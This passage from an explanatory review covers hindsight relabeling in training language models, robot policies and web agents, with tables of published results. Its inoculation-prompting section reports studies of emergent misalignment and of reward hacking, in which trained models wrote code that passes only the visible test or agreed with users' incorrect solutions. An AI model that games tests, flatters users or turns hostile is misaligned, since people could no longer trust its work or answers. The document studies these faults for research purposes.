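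Two features of the evaluation probably inflate all the trained models' scores. The largest gains were on MulDimIF, a benchmark whose creators also supplied part of the training data. The same language model judged style and coherence in both training and testing, so a model that had learned what this judge rates highly would score well on them in the tests.

If the checks are right, the answer satisfies the shorter instruction, but that instruction can be too easy because the checks cover only the constraints, not the answer's overall quality. As described, the algorithm gives an answer that meets none of the constraints full reward for the bare task, even if it is a bad answer to that task. This should become less common later in training, when the program favours answers that meet more constraints.

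Zhang, Yao and colleagues say their work adapts HER and that nobody had yet explored HER-based methods in reinforcement learning for language models. They don't mention HIR, but their claim may be literally true because HIR trains by supervised learning.

### Changing the target to the result

The 2026 arithmetic paper relabels answers to the Countdown puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. When a derivation ends at a different number, the program rewrites the question with that number as the target.

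Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, which 3 × 7 + 5 would reach. Here are two ways to fail:

| What the model writes | New target | Is the text a success for the new target? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 = 15, 15 + 7 = 22 | 22 | yes |
| 3 × 5 = 16, 16 + 7 = 23 | 23, the number on the last line | no, because 3 × 5 + 7 is 22 |
| 3 × 5 = 16, 16 + 7 = 23 | 22, the true value | only the choice of operations is right |

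In the top row every step is valid, so the model has correctly solved a different puzzle. In the other two rows it made a mistake, and neither target makes the text a correct solution. The last number in a derivation is a claim that may be false, unlike the position of a puck, which is a fact about the world. If the goal map uses that number as the new goal, training will reward the model for writing that 3 × 5 is 16.

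Recomputing the expression gives a true target, but the derivation still contains the false steps. To relabel only true successes, the program would have to check every line and discard derivations with an error. It would also have to discard derivations that use a number the puzzle doesn't provide, because changing the target can't fix them.

The paper describes relabeled answers as successful demonstrations, but its pseudocode has the model write new answers to the relabeled puzzle. The false steps then earn no reward directly, and relabeling supplies practice puzzles. The slip still matters because 3, 5 and 7 can't make 23, so the relabeled puzzle has no solution. A valid derivation shows that the new puzzle is solvable and that the model has recently solved it.

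The experiments used a model with only half a billion parameters. Without relabeling, it solved 56 percent of the puzzles on a single attempt after 100 training steps and 46 percent after 150. With relabeling, it solved 58 percent after 130 steps and 64 percent after 200. When the model got 16 attempts per puzzle and needed only one success, it did better without relabeling, with a best result of 84 percent compared with 76 percent. Training tended to collapse beyond 200 steps, which the paper attributes to overfitting on the relabeled targets.

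The higher single-attempt score is promising, but the training lengths differ and the test covers only one kind of puzzle. The results also don't show how many of the failures were valid derivations rather than slips.

### Bad answers with honest labels

HIR trains a model to write wrong answers when instructed to. This training could also make the model answer ordinary questions wrongly. HIR outperformed filtered imitation, which suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit, at least in accuracy on those tasks.

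Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, provide further indirect evidence. They put a bad and a good answer to the same question into one text, each after a label such as "Bad:" or "Good:", and train the model to predict the answers but not the labels. A user then gets the answer the model writes after "Good:". To keep the model from copying the earlier answer, they hide up to 5 percent of the preceding tokens during training.

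The researchers hired 75 people to compare summaries from models trained in different ways. The table averages their ratings of accuracy, coherence and coverage, in percent.

| Alternative training method | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the alternative | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only the good answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Cloning all answers, one label each | 42.3 | 29.6 | 28.2 |
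| Cloning good answers and suppressing bad ones | 61.7 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 45.3 | 30.8 | 24.0 |

Training on labeled bad answers did no visible harm here, and raters preferred the resulting model to one trained only on good answers. In dialogue, they also judged it more harmless in 44.0 percent of comparisons, against 18.6 percent for the model trained only on good answers, with the rest ties. Directly lowering the probability of bad answers worked much worse than labeling them. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with cloning good answers, perhaps because they were less able to use the labels.

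Liu and colleagues trace hindsight relabeling to HER and call HIR a special case of their method, Chain of Hindsight, with one answer per text. In their tests, they always gave the model the label "Good:", so they did not measure its behavior without a label, where a leak would be easiest to see.

### Asking for the fault during training

Research on inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, does test behavior under ordinary instructions. When training data show a useful skill along with a fault, the developer adds an instruction to produce the fault before training and removes it when the model goes into use. Two groups published the idea in the same month under the same main title.

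*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never spoke Spanish without that instruction, though it often still wrote in capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. Under ordinary instructions, the model then reliably answered in French rather than Spanish. This training data resembles HIR's mixture of labeled failures and successes.

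They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, like expressing hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this unrelated misbehavior.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it makes the fault less surprising. When a model chooses from a list of options, cloning one of them raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 under ordinary instructions and 0.9 after a request for Spanish. The request reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, so training should change the model's general behavior less.

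In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other faults. In one experiment, they trained a model only on programs that cheat by returning the value that a visible test expects. They tried four wordings of an added instruction to write code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. With two of the wordings, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from changing the prompt.

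In most of the experiments, instructions that drew out the fault more strongly before training also contained it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the explanation based on surprise. The cheating experiment doesn't fit, because the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training.

Neither group mentions hindsight relabeling when introducing inoculation. Tan and colleagues compare it with conditional pretraining, which adds descriptions to the texts that a model first learns from. But inoculation closely resembles relabeling. Wichers and colleagues describe their approach as changing the instruction to match what the training signal rewards, and they propose a future version that samples answers from the model under one prompt and trains on them under another, which HIR already does. HIR rewrites the instruction so that the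 model can learn from a failure, while inoculation does so to keep the model from repeating the failure under other instructions.

An inoculating instruction also doesn't have to describe the training answers accurately. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction reduced misalignment even when the answers only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### When the fault persists

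The instruction keeps only the behavior it describes from spreading to other prompts, and sometimes it fails to do even that. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, the instruction mentioned malice but not code. General hostility was rare but still present in the trained models, and they kept writing insecure code under ordinary instructions.

The fault can come back under other instructions, because training tied it to certain contexts without removing it. The inoculated models still gave broadly misaligned answers under a system prompt about writing code, though the prompt did not ask for them. (The paper quotes this prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.)

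Small changes in wording matter too. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it praises a user's correct solution, and the model also learned to agree with incorrect solutions. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this false agreement, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but left the false agreement unchanged or made it worse.

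Some models also fail to follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to draw out bad advice or broader misalignment before training, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got the strongest effect from asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If Wichers and colleagues' correlation holds for such models, a plain, truthful label may be too weak to keep the fault from appearing under other instructions.

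HIR's instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" describes only one fault in an answer that may also be rude, cite a source that doesn't exist or stop halfway. The insecure-code result suggests that the model could repeat these faults when answering ordinary questions, and a test that only counts correct answers wouldn't detect them. A developer could look for them by comparing the model with one trained by filtered imitation, using everyday prompts that don't mention right or wrong answers.

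## Instructions written by a model for failed robot and software runs

HIR can choose between "correct" and "wrong" by checking an answer key. A robot arm or web agent makes dozens of moves in one run, and no answer key lists the instructions that the run fulfilled. A person or a model has to write an instruction that matches what happened, and if it doesn't match, the agent learns the wrong meaning for that instruction.

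### From a goal map to a sentence

Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explain that HER's goal map doesn't work for language because most arm positions satisfy no instruction that anybody would give. They therefore drop the map and keep only a test, which can check whether a state satisfies a given instruction but can't propose an instruction.

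In one simulated experiment, a robot arm is told to touch one of two objects. When it touches the wrong one, the program replaces the instruction with one that matches what the arm did. The experiment compared two ways to write the new instruction. A hard-coded labeler reads from the simulator which object the arm touched, so it is always right. The other labeler is a neural network trained on the arm's successful runs to predict the instruction from the sequence of states.

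In the hardest version, with nine colours and three shapes, the success rate reached about 0.65 with learned labels, compared with 0.3 with exact labels and 0.4 without relabeling. Yet the network predicted only 70 to 85 percent of words correctly. Röder and colleagues suggest that the errors add useful variety.

False labels may not help. Each version had only five training runs, and the gains were small in the easiest version. Some of the network's errors may be harmless, because the instructions use "box", "block" and "square" for the same shape, and the arm's movement doesn't show which word the instruction contained. The accuracy figure comes from successful runs, so it doesn't measure how well the network labels failures.

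### A vision-language model labels robot runs

A simulator can record which object the arm touched, but a real robot often has only a camera, so Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model to label the videos. The robot's policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

They train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In simulation, the robot makes eight attempts at each instruction, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

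The method, Learning from Hindsight, adds four steps for groups that succeed less than 80 percent of the time:

1. The program picks one failed attempt at random.
2. The vision-language model receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper touched nothing, it answers "Nothing" and the program writes no new label for the group. Otherwise it writes one instruction of under 20 words.
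3. In a separate query for each of the eight videos, the same model judges whether the robot completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
4. The program trains the policy on the group under both the original instruction and the new one.

Suppose all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, and the new instruction is "put the tape in the bowl". The model answers "yes" for three videos, "unsure" for one and "no" for four. The rewards average 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.46.

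| Judgment | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1.21 |
| Unsure | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| No | 0 | −0.94 |

The unsure attempt has almost no influence here, as intended. But if the model had answered "unsure" once and "no" seven times, the unsure attempt would have an advantage of 2.65, the same as a clear success would have in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.5 and 1. The training code discards groups with a very low average reward, which may exclude this group.

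The policy was following a different instruction when it made these attempts, so the program also has to correct for the change of instruction. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of the action probabilities under the two instructions over all earlier steps. On these runs, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which would have left most attempts with almost no weight. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio at the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

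### What the robots learned

The main tests use LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks in which the scene is the same as in the policy's earlier demonstrations, but the policy has to handle a different object or reach a different result. Xu and colleagues compared their method with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a learned reward for progress toward the original instruction. They trained each version four times on each of four groups of ten tasks.

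Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's best level after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. By step 40, Learning from Hindsight was ahead on all four groups of tasks. The progress reward did not close the gap. The method saves robot attempts but not computation, since labeling and judging took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end graphics processors.

The measure behind the fivefold saving gives the most weight to tasks where the policy started worst. It divides the increase in success rate by the old rate, so going from 1 to 10 percent counts as a gain of 9, while going from 50 to 100 percent counts as a gain of 1.

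On the single task "close the microwave", the policy's success rate started at zero and stayed there with GRPO. With relabeling, it reached 60 percent by step 60 and later 94 percent. The new instructions included "put the mug inside the microwave" and "pull the microwave door open", which is the opposite of the original command. Xu and colleagues think the robot learned about the door and the microwave from these runs, then combined that with what it already knew about closing things.

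On a physical arm, the task involved the green container and the bowl, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded. The policy had often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent without. If each evaluation had 32 attempts, as the published settings suggest, those rates correspond to 18 and 7 successes. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

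The learning rule also mattered. On ten of the simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' adaptation of HIR, which imitates relabeled runs, scored 1.5 percent by step 20, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for their own method. HIR raises the probability of every relabeled attempt, while GRPO also lowers the probability of attempts that failed the new instruction.

### How accurate are the labels?

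Xu and colleagues did not measure how many of their labels were true, but they provide indirect evidence. In one test on the microwave task, they kept the attempts, rewards and advantages but swapped the new instructions between groups. Success fell from 94 percent to 0, so the original labels must have carried information about the behavior. The test doesn't show how much harm a few false labels would do, because it mismatched the labels throughout.

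Other tests removed one safeguard at a time. Learning slowed when the model had no list of objects, and when it couldn't answer "Nothing" or couldn't answer "unsure". A vision-language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion still produced most of the gain.

One of the examples Xu and colleagues published is probably a false label. The robot's instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model's new label was "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". They present it as a reminder that the model can still hallucinate. The separate query may not catch such errors, because the same model answers it from the same video and may misperceive the movement again.

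### New requests for failed web tasks

In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) applies relabeling to language-model agents that use websites and software tools, and has people check the labels. The websites come from WebArena, a benchmark with tasks such as finding a product or managing a software project. Ding collected 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones on 612 tasks and kept 200 other tasks for testing. Ding deliberately used a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to produce the runs.

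Each failed run goes through four stages:

1. A detector classifies the failure. It discards runs that produced nothing useful and runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the run accomplished, using only facts that appear in the agent's observations.
3. One model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a new user request that the run would satisfy and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the request with the full run and gives its own rating. Both ratings have to reach a threshold, for which 0.5 worked best. The writer gets up to three tries, and the program rejects the run if no request qualifies.
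4. The program turns accepted pairs into training examples.

The model also learns from the training examples that the run fits the new request better than the original. The method that deletes missed constraints from an instruction makes a similar comparison for single answers. When Ding left the comparison out, one trained model's success rate dropped from 26.5 to 24.0 percent.

Three doctoral students in language processing judged samples of the accepted pairs without seeing the models' ratings. The table shows their judgments alongside the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B after training on each version of the data.

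| Training data | False labels | Success on the 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | – | 17.8% |
| With failed runs under random requests | not measured | 20.4% |
| With relabeled runs, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| With relabeled runs, one model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| With relabeled runs, same model twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| With relabeled runs, two models | 2.9% | 26.5% |

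Success rises as false labels become rarer, but the success rates in the last three rows are close. Each figure averages three training runs, which typically varied by about 0.4 points. Relabeling also did better than the strongest alternative method, which extracts reusable workflows from successful runs and scored 22.4 percent.

Surprisingly, adding the random requests beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, almost a third of the full method's gain. Ding describes them as harmful, but only in comparison with the full method. A model can perhaps learn how to search and click on these sites even when the request is wrong, so some of the benefit of relabeling may come from additional practice material, not from accurate labels.

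Ding's example of a good relabeling contains an error that both models missed. In a software project, a user wanted a list of his open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, then filtered for recent updates and got 8. It reported 8 open issues, all recent, and no stale ones. But the 3 issues it had filtered out were apparently the ones the user wanted.

The new request asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues with those details. But the agent's final answer mentions only eight issues and lists none of them. A model trained on this pair could learn to find the right data and then report it wrongly. The evidence rule compares the request with what the agent observed, but here it should also have compared the request with what the agent told the user.

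Newer models also struggle to find such errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that even the strongest general-purpose models find the first mistake in only a minority of long runs.

### What a second judge adds

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 labels, of which 600 are true. If a judge accepts 95 percent of the true labels (570) and 10 percent of the false ones (40), then 93 percent of the accepted labels are true.

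A second judge with the same accuracy helps only if it makes different errors. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it accepts 95 percent of the 570 true labels and 10 percent of the 40 false ones.

| Check | True labels accepted | False labels accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| One judge | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 542 | 4 | 99% |
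| Two judges that make the same errors | 570 | 40 | 93% |

The accepted labels are also less reliable when fewer of the proposed labels are true. If only 200 of the 1,000 labels were true, one judge would accept 190 true labels and 80 false ones, so only about 70 percent of the accepted labels would be true. An untrained robot that mostly moves by accident could lead a labeler to propose this many false labels, which is a good reason to let the labeler answer "Nothing" before any judge is used.

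Ding chose models from different developers to make their errors more independent. With one model, the program accepted 2,340 of the 3,000 runs (78.0 percent), of which about 138 had false labels. With two models, it accepted about 2,144, of which about 62 had false labels. By this rough estimate from the published figures, adding the second model kept about 95 percent of the true labels but only about 45 percent of the false ones.

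That is much worse than the 10 percent in the example. The second model may make the same errors as the first, or it may accept false labels too readily, and these figures don't show which. The estimate is also uncertain because the annotators found only about 10 false labels in the one-model sample and 4 in the two-model sample.

A gap in the procedure may explain some of the remaining errors. If no request passes both models, the program can fall back on a request whose score from the writing model was slightly below the threshold, down to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5. In the published algorithm, these requests can enter the training data without being checked by the second model, though higher-scoring requests must pass that check. Ding does not report how often this happened.

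Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Terminal-World* (2026), four models from different developers judged whether agents had completed their tasks in 300 command-line runs, all of which had failed an automatic check. The models rated between 63 and 70 percent of the runs as completed, and they largely agreed on which ones.

*Terminal-World* concludes that a failed check doesn't make a whole run wrong. The models may be right that the check was too strict. If so, many of these runs already achieved the original goal and need no new label. But the models may also all tend to accept a run as successful when the agent appears to have finished. Having people judge a few dozen runs would help decide between these explanations.

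### Testing a new task by running it

An agent can also attempt the new task. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) use such attempts to write a knowledge base, a set of documents that the agent consults while it works. The agent's weights stay the same. A document might explain how and when to export a file from an office program and how to check the result.

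For each selected failed run, a language model summarizes what the agent did and writes a task that the same behavior would have solved. The agent then attempts that task from the start and succeeds about half the time. Another model extracts lessons from every attempt, writing warnings about what to avoid if the attempt is labeled a failure and instructions to follow if it is labeled a success.

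Re-running the agent means the accuracy of the first label matters less, because the new attempt gets its own grade, but that grade still has to be right. The tests use a customer-service benchmark, a spreadsheet benchmark and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. OSWorld's scripts check only its own tasks, so a newly invented task has to be graded another way.

The table gives success rates in percent for the best version of BREW. The two OSWorld columns are for agents that include different language models.

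| Knowledge base | OSWorld, o3 | OSWorld, GPT-5.2 | Customer service | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 | 44.3 |
| Without relabeled tasks | 56.8 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 46.8 |
| With relabeled tasks | 61.7 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 48.5 |

Relabeling improved all four results by 1.7 to 4.9 points. The largest gain is about 17 of OSWorld's 349 test tasks, and came from relabeling only about 10 failed runs. But the agent also had those extra attempts to learn from, and building the knowledge base took about 40 percent more language model calls. A comparison with 10 extra attempts at ordinary tasks would show how much of the gain comes from relabeling itself.

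### True labels that miss the point

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a total in this year's budget, but the agent opens last year's file and stops. The label "Open last year's budget" correctly describes what the agent did, so an accurate judge would accept it. But training on a thousand such labels would teach the agent only to open files, which it could probably do already, and not to correct totals.

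In Röder and colleagues' simulation, this problem hardly arises because the task is only to touch objects, and the program relabels only when the arm touches the other object. Xu and colleagues have a wider range of possible labels, which they keep close to the task by listing the objects in the scene and requiring contact with one of them. They also continue to train on the original instruction, and weight the relabeled part so that the two initially have roughly equal influence.

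These rules still allow labels of doubtful use. One attempt at "put the plate on the stove" was relabeled "move the bowl to the left side of the table". The robot could get better at moving bowls and then do so when a command mentions the plate. Xu and colleagues checked for a similar problem in the microwave task, where the robot often went for the mug in early attempts. By the end of training, it no longer did so when told to close the microwave, because the relabeled runs had taught it to associate the mug with other instructions.

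Policies trained on one set of tasks were also tested on eight instructions from another set, with unfamiliar scenes. Relabeling did better than GRPO on five, tied on two and did worse on one. Relabeling every group worked less well than relabeling only groups with success rates below 80 percent. The researchers suggest that the extra labels diluted training on the original task once the robot was already good at it.

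Ding's relabeler has to write a natural request about as complex as the original, which should exclude most requests that only ask to open a file. The new request can be about a different subject. Ding grouped the requests by meaning and found that the relabeled ones covered 14 of 18 kinds of task, while the successful runs covered 11. These counts measure variety, but varied requests could still be far from what users want.

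The gains for different kinds of failure are more informative. Ding measured how much each kind helped on WebArena compared with training on successes alone:

| Kind of failed run | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | 11.0 |
| Missed one of the user's conditions | 9.6 |
| Repeated the same action | 3.4 |
| Tool crashed or returned an error | 2.0 |

Runs that had done much of the requested work helped most. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit has practised nearly everything the user asked for. A run that repeats one click may be labeled accurately, but a model can learn little from it. The training also helped with other software. Trained only on WebArena runs, the model solved 66.6 percent of the tasks in ToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, compared with 57.1 percent after training only on successes.

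BREW can filter out irrelevant lessons after writing them. It bases half of a document's score on how well the agent does on separate tasks using the knowledge base that contains it, and half on how easily a search finds it. A document about opening last year's budget should score poorly on both. The agent also retrieves only the three most relevant documents, so a useless one is less likely to affect its work.

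For robots that follow directions through a building, *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) proposes labels that describe the whole path instead of only the place where the robot stopped. These labels are more like the directions a person would give, but the model can get each added detail wrong, so the method also checks the label's meaning.

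Other researchers keep the final goal unchanged. In *MemeMind* (2026), the agent keeps the user's question and plans a new search for evidence, guided by a reference answer. *CoachSI* (2026) relabels robot runs in the opposite direction from HER. A language model coaches the robot through a task with a series of instructions. The program keeps only the runs that complete the task and replaces their coaching instructions with the original instruction. Every label therefore describes the task the designer wants, but the robot gets no new training data until a coached run succeeds.
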